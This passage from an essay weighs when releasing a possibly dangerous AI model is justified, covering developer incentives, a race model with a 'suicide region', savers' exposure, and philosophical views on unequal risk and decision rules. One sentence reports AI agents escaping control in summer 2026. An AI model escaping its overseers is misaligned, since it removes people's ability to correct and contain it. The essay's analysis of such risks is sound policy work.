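Developers know that the danger exists. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, some current and former Anthropic employees said they believed there was a real risk of AI wiping out humanity. Developers may still misjudge the size of the risk, and career choice probably skews them toward underestimating it. Suppose 100 engineers estimate the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, and their average answer of 5% happens to be right. The ten who gave the lowest estimate, 0.5%, will have the fewest qualms about founding an AI company. If they are the ones who do, the people deciding on releases will put the risk at a tenth of its true level.

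This reply concedes part of the objection. Excessive optimism is a mistake about facts, and Guerreiro and colleagues found that a tax would not correct it. But a developer's incentives also affect how much it learns. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and a $1 billion test would catch the danger a tenth of the time. The test is worth about $8 trillion to the world. The founder owns 2% of the company, so he would pay $20 million of the cost. The test would lower his own chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $10 million to him, so he skips it. If the model then kills everyone, he really won't have known it was dangerous, but he didn't know because the test was worth less to him than his share of its cost.

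Critics also suspect that developers are unusually willing to gamble with other people's lives. The psychological evidence is mixed. Ang, writing for Singapore Management University's research office, reports that in earlier research people often made more cautious decisions for themselves than for others. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which compares how AI models handle risky choices, cites the opposite finding, that people are often more cautious when deciding for someone else. Neither finding is much evidence about a founder who decides for himself and everyone else at once. It is safer to assume that developers have ordinary attitudes to risk and ask whether those are enough to keep them from a reckless release.

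### Racing toward an expected loss

A cautious, well-informed developer might still release a dangerous system if it expected a rival to do so. In December 2025, David Tan, a finance researcher, presented a model of this problem and called its central result the "suicide region". The revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), describes two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of human mental work.

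The system is worth V to whoever deploys it first, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each competitor suffers a loss of D, no matter which of them deployed it. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, so the two payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a competitor leads or follows, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. It prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

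For example, suppose the system costs $100 billion to deploy, has a 90% chance of being safe, and would do $10 trillion of damage to each competitor if it isn't safe. The table gives the lowest value of the prize at which deployment makes sense by each of three standards.

| Standard | Formula | Lowest value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | I/π | $111 billion |
| The leader expects a gain after counting its own ruin | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | $1.22 trillion |
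| The two competitors together expect a gain | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | $2.33 trillion |

The suicide region, the range of prize values in which both competitors rush into an expected loss, runs from $111 billion to $1.22 trillion. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, a competitor expects to lose $200 billion by deploying the system but $1 trillion by letting its rival go first, so each hurries to deploy. A worse disaster widens the region. If the damage were $100 trillion to each competitor, the top would rise to $11.2 trillion while the bottom stayed at $111 billion.

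A developer that fears for itself still deploys too early, because it leaves out the harm to the other party. The gap between $1.22 trillion and $2.33 trillion is therefore the most direct answer to the claim that developers would die too. Suppose the prize is worth $2 trillion and the leader does not fear its rival. The leader expects to gain $700 billion, even after counting its own ruin in full, so it deploys. The rival expects to lose $1 trillion, so together they can expect to be $300 billion worse off.

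The model probably understates this problem. Its measure of what is good for society adds up only the losses of the two competitors. That leaves out about four-fifths of the world's people if the competitors are the United States and China, as Tan mostly has in mind, and nearly everybody if they are two companies.

### How sure is each side that the other will go?

Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as the other side doesn't attack either. Waiting offers no such safety in his model because he compares leading only with following. He leaves out the case in which neither competitor deploys and neither suffers a disaster. With a $1 trillion prize, deploying means an expected loss of $200 billion, and waiting means an expected loss of $1 trillion multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Waiting is better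 if that chance is below 20%.

The size of the disaster then matters again. With damage of $100 trillion each, a competitor that deploys expects to lose $9.2 trillion and a follower $10 trillion, so waiting is better unless the rival is more than 92% likely to deploy. The prospect of a large enough catastrophe therefore deters a developer, but only if the developer sees some chance that its rivals will hold back.

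Tan acknowledges that it matters whether competitors are already racing, as they are in his model. He discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which competitors can still choose whether to race. They found that mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Which model fits AI depends partly on how many developers there are. If four rivals are each 10% likely to deploy, there is a 34% chance that at least one will, which is enough to make deployment the better choice in the $1 trillion example.

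Tan also argues that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too pessimistic. If an accident made every developer more confident that the others would stop, it could lower the chance of a rival deploying enough that racing was no longer worthwhile. After the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading American developers publicly favoured slowing down together. Their statements don't prove that they will slow down, but such statements can change what developers believe about their rivals.

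Concern about safety can make the race to deploy AI worse. Suppose each competitor believes that its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. With $10 trillion of damage at stake, each thinks that going first reduces its expected loss by $1 trillion, and so would deploy even a system that earned nothing. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. At most one of them can be right, and if one is, the world is better off when that one wins a race that somebody was going to win anyway. An engineer who stays at a company because a less careful person would replace her reasons the same way, and she may be right about her replacement while thousands of colleagues elsewhere think the same about theirs.

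Two remedies could close the suicide region in the model. A regulator could make a developer deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage to each competitor, or $20 trillion in the example, to align the developer's interest with the joint interest of both. Tan grants that nobody could pay this, though a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the competitors could agree to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need to receive about 48% of it, which leaves so little advantage in winning that neither has a reason to hurry. Both remedies work by changing developers' incentives, not by informing them of a danger they had overlooked.

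### Users and savers

Far more people gain from AI as users or savers than as founders of AI developers. Users, as we have seen, get value worth several times what they pay. Savers are part-owners of AI companies, often without having chosen to be. *Got a 401(k)?* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the seven largest technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, make up a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten stocks make up 39% of the index. Nearly two-thirds of people with workplace retirement accounts at the investment firm Fidelity keep everything in a target-date fund, which typically moves money from shares into bonds as the saver nears retirement.

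These stakes are too small to give savers much reason to care about any one release. The American stock market is worth about $80 trillion. If the release in the earlier example raised the developer's value by $50 billion, a saver with $100,000 spread across the whole market would gain about $62, while the founder with 2% of the company would gain $1 billion.

Savers also share the losses if investors lose faith in AI. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, puts the value of AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion. He calculates that shareholders would lose around $40 trillion if American share prices fell back to their historic average relative to profits. The saver's $100,000 would become about $50,000.

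People need not own AI stocks to bear the risks of a downturn, as the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, points out in its introduction to *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026). According to Baker, companies would stop building data centres, and shareholders who felt poorer would spend less. If they spent 3 cents less for every dollar they had lost, spending would fall by $1.2 trillion a year, about 4% of American output, and waiters and shop assistants would lose their jobs. Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, a report written with Americans for Financial Reform, warns that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into a wider crisis. A waiter with no savings would miss the rise in share prices but could still lose his job when they fell, which puts him close to Hansson's group of people who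 are only exposed.

But a crash can happen without anyone missing a danger. Investors could lose faith because AI products were disappointing, or because a developer held back a safe model. The waiter's case shows that the gains from AI shares are less widely spread than the losses, which supports critics who worry about inequality, but it is weak evidence about how many dangerous models developers will release.

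Owning AI shares may also make savers worse at protecting themselves. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that because Americans' retirement savings depend so heavily on about a dozen technology companies, it is politically difficult to regulate those companies in ways that might lower their value. If a safety rule cut the value of all AI-related shares by a tenth, a saver with $100,000, about $30,000 of it in those shares, would lose about $3,000. If she values her life at $10 million, the rule is still worth it to her if it lowers her chance of dying in an AI disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points. But she may oppose it anyway, because her next statement would show the loss and not the reduced risk.

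### A difference of degree

The division into insiders and outsiders is roughly right for fraud, where the developer bears almost none of the harm, but wrong for extinction, where everybody is exposed. People exposed to extinction still differ in how much they gain relative to what they stand to lose, which the release formula measures as the ratio of a person's benefit share to their harm share.

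The table applies the formula to the same six people, again for a release that brings $1 trillion if it is safe and kills everyone if it isn't. The gains are invented. Each remaining year of life counts as $250,000, except for the founder, who values his life at $100 billion. The last column is also the multiple of society's odds that each person would accept.

| Person | Gain if the model is safe | Own loss in extinction | Highest odds of extinction they would accept | Benefit share divided by harm share |
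|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1 to 100 | 800 |
| Paying user, 40 years left | $1,000 | $10 million | 1 to 10,000 | 8 |
| Retired saver, 16 years left | $250 | $4 million | 1 to 16,000 | 5 |
| Child, 72 years left | $250 | $18 million | 1 to 72,000 | 1.1 |
| Person without internet access, 40 years left | $5 | $10 million | 1 to 2 million | 0.04 |
| Displaced worker, 40 years left | Loses $30,000 | $10 million | None | Below zero |

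The paying user, though an outsider, would also release the model too readily. He gains eight times the world average and would lose no more than the average person, so if he ran the company and thought only of himself, he would accept eight times the risk that is best for everyone. The person without internet access would accept far too little risk. With these figures, the gap between those two outsiders is twice as wide as the gap between the user and the founder. Other figures would change the size of the gaps, but any release that mainly benefits people with internet access in rich countries will divide outsiders from each other as well as from developers.

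Experts also see the difference in exposure as one of degree. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking them to rate how vulnerable various groups are to 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts typically rated users and the affected public 4 or 5 and developers 3 or 4. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data only 2 on most risks. These ratings are opinions and don't measure anyone's harm share, and the experts agreed much less about who is moderately vulnerable than about who is extremely vulnerable. Still, few of them seem to think that developers are safe from what they build. The developers' scores reflect lawsuits, damaged reputations and new regulation more than direct injury.

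The same experts gave developers and governments the highest scores, 4 or 5, for responsibility to deal with the risks, and the affected public only 2 or 3. One explained that the public lacks the power to reduce the danger. That lack of power is a separate complaint from the unequal sharing of benefit and harm. A founder whose share of the harm equaled his share of the benefit would still be choosing for eight billion people who had not asked him to, and Hermansson and Hansson's questions about who decides would have the same answers as before.

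*Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that the dangers of AI are real but that developers should not regulate themselves, and calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Wider control would not necessarily set the threshold that is best for the world in total, because gains from AI are so uneven that most people get much less than the average. If the median person gained $20 from the release instead of the average $125, and everyone voted only for themselves, the majority would accept about a sixth of the odds of danger that maximise the total benefit. They would hold back some models that were worth releasing. They would also bear much of the loss from that mistake, though they would have had a vote on it.

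## Does an unequal burden justify more caution?

Society's threshold in the release formula depends only on the total benefit B and the total harm H, not on who gains or loses. Many critics of fast release therefore want more than better incentives for developers. They think society should require a lower probability of danger when the people a missed danger would harm are not the people who profit from the release.

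### Producer risk and consumer risk

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defended a view of this kind in 1991, writing mainly about nuclear power and toxic chemicals. Producer risk is the risk of rejecting a harmless product (a false alarm), and consumer risk is the risk of accepting a harmful one (a miss). The names imply that producers lose from false alarms and consumers lose from misses.

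Shrader-Frechette thought risk assessors usually protect producers. Like scientists, they hesitate to announce an effect that may not exist, and like criminal courts, they presume innocence. She argued that neither comparison fits. Pure scientists try to avoid false beliefs, whereas regulators decide what may happen to other people. Criminal courts favour the defendant as the more vulnerable party, but when a factory emits a suspected poison, the public is more vulnerable than the factory.

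Her case for protecting the public first has eight premises:

1. Protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits.
2. Producers get most of the benefit from risky technologies, so they should bear most of the risks and costs.
3. The public has less money and information than producers and so needs more protection.
4. People have a right to bodily security, and no payment can make up for a death.
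5. Nobody may use some people as a means to other people's ends, so unequal treatment is acceptable only if it benefits everyone, including the people it burdens.
6. Nobody should impose a risk on people who have not given free and informed consent.
7. Society may override people's choices to protect others, but not to make them accept more danger than they want.
8. Ignoring the public's fears can lead to accidents and civil disobedience.

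To support the third premise, she cited a case from Michigan, where a toxic chemical got into cattle feed in 1973. Officials denied the farmers' complaints, the large newspapers did not examine the crisis for four years, and nine million people ate contaminated meat.

She concluded that when nobody knows the probabilities, producers should have to prove that a technology is acceptable. She did not think the public's safety must always take priority, because a particular technology's benefits might be large enough to outweigh it.

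### When the public also loses from false alarms

The argument also relies on her claim that if regulators wrongly reject a safe technology, industry bears the main losses, and they are financial. But with AI, users and patients may lose more than developers do.

In the earlier example, a safe model brings $1 trillion in benefits and a dangerous one does $100 trillion of harm. Suppose the developer would bear 0.5% of the harm, and a regulator ignores the developer's gains and losses. If the developer would have kept 90% of the benefit, which fits Shrader-Frechette's picture of industry, the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If it would have kept 5%, the threshold falls only to 0.95%, so a regulator who cared only about the public would be almost as willing to allow the model's release as one who cared about everybody.

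Several of the premises can also support release. If the people who benefit should bear the risks, users should bear many of them. Patients waiting for a treatment are vulnerable too, and their deaths are as final as those a dangerous model causes. A ban that leads to a patient's death does not benefit everyone, so it fails the fifth premise just as a reckless release does. The seventh premise supports caution only if the public wants it.

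Her description fits better when one company pauses alone and its customers can use a rival's model. Saeri and colleagues point out that pausing puts such a developer at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society benefits from the added safety.

The premise about consent doesn't depend on who loses from a false alarm. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, but Häggström accepts that AI projects can't require every individual's consent, because one refusal could then stop any project that affected many people. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

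Such voters might choose a higher or lower threshold, so the argument from consent is mainly about who should decide. Relatedly, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that people who depend on decisions about AI that they cannot influence are at risk of domination.

### Harming people and failing to help them

Shrader-Frechette's first premise also holds if the same people lose from both errors. Many people think it is worse to harm patients than to fail to help them, even when the losses are equal. On that view, a company whose model shuts down a hospital has done something worse than a company that never releases a diagnostic tool.

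We can add this to the release formula by counting each dollar of harm as k dollars of lost benefit. Society should then release when

p/(1 − p) < B/(kH)

If k is 3, the threshold in the $1 trillion example falls from 1% to 0.33%. We can't determine what k should be by measurement, and people who reject the distinction will set it at 1.

The distinction is less clear for AI than for a leaking chemical plant. If terrorists use a model to make a virus, they do the killing and the developer has made it easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick at a person from a high building with throwing one without checking whether anyone is below. A developer that skips its safety tests resembles the careless thrower. One that tests thoroughly and still misses the danger is less to blame, though the harm to the victims is the same.

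It also matters who holds the model back. A developer that withholds its own model takes nothing from anyone, but a government that bans the model stops a willing company from selling it to a willing patient, which is closer to harming the patient. The first premise therefore supports caution by developers more strongly than it supports a ban, although a government can reply that it is protecting people who never agreed to the risk.

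Even if harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, some benefits can outweigh a small risk of harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm would violate someone's rights. If any probability did, driving through a town would violate the rights of the people who live there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it.

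### Permanent and concentrated losses

A miss can do permanent harm, while a false alarm often only delays a benefit. The formula already reflects this difference if B is the loss from the delay, so lowering the threshold again because the harm is permanent would count the same fact twice. Permanence matters separately for fairness, because nobody can compensate the dead, including patients who die waiting for a treatment.

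Some philosophers also object to concentrating a risk on a few people. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak that threatens a chemical factory. Sending in the only repairman would stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas would spare him but expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he is sent in and ten if the gas is vented. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him, because of what that would do to him.

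Philosophers disagree about how much this concern should count. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, reports that Norman Daniels and Seth Lazar would use it at most to break ties, while others, including Johann Frick and Michael Otsuka, think it can justify saving fewer lives. Żuradzki examines one precise version of the idea, which values each person's chance of survival at its square root. An extra percentage point then counts for more when it goes to someone who will probably die than to someone who will probably live.

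Giving more weight to people with worse survival chances can favour release. Suppose a medical model would raise the survival chances of 1,000 dying patients from 10% to 20%, saving 100 lives on average. Its release would also raise the risk of death by two in a million for each of 100 million other people, causing 200 deaths on average. Counting every death equally favours holding the model back. Adding up the square roots of people's survival chances instead gives a gain of 131 for the patients and a loss of 100 for everyone else, which favours release.

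But the answer changes if we make the comparison before anyone knows who will fall ill. If each of the 100 million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a patient, the model raises each person's chance of survival by one in a million but lowers it by two in a million, so everyone would prefer to hold it back. Żuradzki found a similar reversal with vaccines, where the group that deserved priority depended on whether he compared whole age groups or only the people who would be infected.

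Extinction threatens everyone with the same fate, so the risk is not concentrated on a few people. Objections to sacrificing a few people for the many therefore give us no extra reason to fear it.

### Choosing without probabilities

Shrader-Frechette argued that when nobody knows the probabilities and the result might be catastrophic, people should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Her main opponent, the economist John Harsanyi, thought that people should always use their best estimates of the probabilities and maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by those estimates.

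Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) attacked maximin with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. Flying to Chicago carries a tiny risk of dying in a crash, so under maximin she must take the dull job. Shrader-Frechette replied that the traveller risks only her own life, while a regulator risks other people's. She added that Harsanyi had called the crash highly unlikely, so his example did not involve unknown probabilities.

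She offered a counterexample in which a foreman discovers a gas leak near a nursing home. If he warns the sheriff, the residents will be safe, but six employees will lose their jobs unless the crew fixes the leak within half an hour. If he stays silent and the crew succeeds, the six will each get a $25,000 bonus. If he stays silent and the crew fails, ten residents will die. The foreman gives each outcome a score and assumes that the crew is as likely to succeed as to fail.

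| | Leak fixed in time | Leak not fixed in time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the sheriff | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Stay silent | 38 | −16 | 11 |

By this calculation the foreman should stay silent, while under maximin he should warn the sheriff. Shrader-Frechette was right that he should give the warning, but the problem is mostly the foreman's scores. If he had scored ten deaths at −19 instead of −16, expected utility would also have favoured a warning. He is like a developer that counts its own gains in full but gives too little weight to other people's deaths. He would do better to correct his scores than to ignore probabilities.

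Her objection to assuming equal probabilities is stronger. In another of her examples, if nuclear plant operators are assumed to be 50% likely to be careless, keeping the plants open scores 25 and closing them scores 20. If the operators are in fact 60% likely to be careless, keeping the plants open scores −20 and closing them scores 18. But this is an argument against a bad estimate, because expected utility also favours closing the plants when the probability is right.

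*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without known probabilities. The table applies them to a model that may bring a benefit B or cause a harm H, assuming that holding it back brings neither.

| Rule | When to release |
|---|---|
| Treat safe and dangerous as equally likely | If B is greater than H |
| Minimax regret: minimise the largest loss from a wrong choice | If B is greater than H |
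| Hurwicz's rule: mix the best and worst outcomes, using a weight for optimism | If B times the weight on the best outcome is greater than H times the weight on the worst |
| Maximin | Never, if the model could do any net harm |

When H is 100 times B, all four rules favour holding the model back, unless someone using Hurwicz's rule gives the best outcome more than 99% of the weight. The choice of rule matters more when the benefit is larger than the harm. Maximin would then still forbid the release, as it would forbid most useful inventions. That result also depends on holding back being safe. If a natural pandemic might kill everyone unless AI helped to make a vaccine, both options would have the same worst outcome, so maximin would not favour either.

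A milder rule avoids some of these problems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of existential risk. The principle concerns worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. The paper also cites a European court ruling that authorities must put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. That ruling is easy to apply when caution only reduces profits, but harder when a false alarm would also lead to deaths, because then both choices threaten health.

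### Three ways of counting

Even if we know the probabilities, we must still decide how to combine different people's gains and losses. Harsanyi defended simply adding them up. He imagined people choosing a society's rules before they knew who they would be, with an equal chance of being anyone, and thought they would choose the rules that gave the highest average wellbeing. John Rawls imagined a similar choice but gave people no probabilities, and thought they would choose the rules that made the worst position as good as possible.

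Harsanyi also had a more formal argument. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, it combines ordinary principles of rational choice with the premise that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. Harsanyi (1978) thought policy decisions could not avoid such principles of rational choice. Shrader-Frechette answered that these principles concern only outcomes and leave out whether people consented and whether an average hides a heavy burden on a minority.

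The second approach is the prioritarianism that Bostrom discussed, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, illustrate it by adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing. If one person has 3 units and another has 1, an extra unit adds more to the total when it goes to the second person, because √3 + √2 is greater than √4 + √1. Replacing the square root with a function that flattens faster increases the extra weight, and in the extreme case only the worst-off person counts. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom also want to reduce the priority for people who freely took a risk they understood, but few victims of an AI pandemic would fit that description.

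Extra weight for the worse off can conflict with Harsanyi's premise. Suppose everyone has 50 units of wellbeing, and a release gives each person a 99% chance of 51 and a 1% chance of zero. Each person's expected wellbeing rises to 50.49, so everyone might want the release. But the expected square root of wellbeing falls from 7.071 to 7.070, so a regulator who used that measure would refuse the release.

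The third approach limits the risk that any one person may bear, whatever others would gain. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman that helps compare the three. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will die on average. Policy A halves everyone's risk. Policy B almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million.

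| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among the million | 1 | 10 |
| Expected deaths among everyone else | 19 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 20 | 11 |
| Sum if deaths among the million count three times | 22 | 31 |

With a plain sum, B is better. If the million are poor and their deaths count more than twice as much as other people's, A is better. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit both policies and leave the choice to one of the other methods, while a limit of 1 in 200,000 would rule out B.

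### A weight of three on the poor

To apply weights to AI, we multiply each group's benefit and harm by its weight, w. Society should then release when

p/(1 − p) < (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …)/(w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …)

The table uses the same $1 trillion benefit and $100 trillion harm, with a weight of 3 for the poor and 1 for everyone else. The third row uses the shares from the earlier extinction example, with the benefit measured in dollars.

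| Poor people's share of the benefit | Poor people's share of the harm | Weighted benefit (trillions) | Weighted harm (trillions) | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 18% | 82% | 1.4 | 264 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 2.6 | 200 | 1.3% |

In the first row, the poor bear half of the harm and get none of the benefit, so the weight halves the threshold. In the second, they bear half of the harm but would also lose half of the benefit if the model were held back. The weight doubles both the total harm and the total benefit, so the threshold stays at 1%, as it would with a weight of 30. Anyone who gives extra weight to poor people's harms must also give it to the benefits they would lose from a false alarm.

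Giving the poor a weight of 3 changes the acceptable odds by at most a factor of three, while a selfish developer who gets 5% of the benefit and bears 0.5% of the harm accepts odds ten times too high. So people who disagree about how much priority the poor deserve may still agree that such a developer's threshold is much too high.

Harsanyi could accept some of these weights, because an extra dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and a plain sum of wellbeing would include that difference. He would object to giving the poor person's gains extra weight just because that person started with less wellbeing. A weight for dollars also shouldn't automatically apply to lives. If every life counts equally but poor people's dollars count three times, the weighted benefit in the third row is still 1.4 trillion, but the harm goes back to 100 trillion and the threshold rises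 to 1.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a powerful AI that would either kill everyone at once or make the economy grow much faster. As in Jones's model, how much risk people should accept for that growth depends on how quickly extra income loses value as they get richer. If it loses value quickly, the highest acceptable risk can be as low as 0.0028%, or about 1 in 36,000. Even a world of identical people would have to decide how much extra wealth is worth, so this reason for caution doesn't depend on an unequal burden.

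### A limit on what one person may bear

British safety regulators already limit the risk to individuals. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond nuclear power. The consultants Burnup and Smith explain that the approach sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region in which a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. For a member of the public, the unacceptable region begins at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

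A limit on individual risk works badly by itself against extinction. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would just meet the British limit, but its expected death toll would be 800,000. The plain sum is eight times as strict, since it allowed a chance of at most 1 in 80,000 in the earlier example of a $1 trillion release.

The limit is the stricter test when the promised benefits are enormous. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence is worth almost any risk below 97%, but a 1 in 10,000 limit would forbid nearly all of those launches. A dying patient could fairly object that the limit protects her from AI but not from her illness, which is far more likely to kill her.

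Whoever sets a limit must also decide whether it applies to each release or to all of them together. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If developers accepted a 2% risk from each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Twenty releases a year, each at the British limit of 1 in 10,000, would expose everyone to a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. To keep the yearly total at 1 in 10,000, each release could carry a risk of only 1 in 200,000, and no existing test can show that a frontier model is that safe.

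Hansson also considers what exposed people get in return. He concludes that a risk must be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This lets people exchange risks, so I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both gain from having roads. A rule that accepted any risk outweighed by somebody's benefit would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. If each risk instead had to benefit every exposed person directly, people could veto strangers' driving.

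A paying user might accept frontier AI on those terms, but someone without internet access, who gains about $5 from a release and could die in a pandemic it causes, would have good reason to refuse. Holding the model back is one way to answer her complaint. Another is to give her more of the benefit, for example by paying for her village's clinic and electricity. That may be better for her than a lower threshold for holding the model back when the danger is fraud or a lost job. But if the danger is extinction, it might make the bargain fairer without making her any safer.
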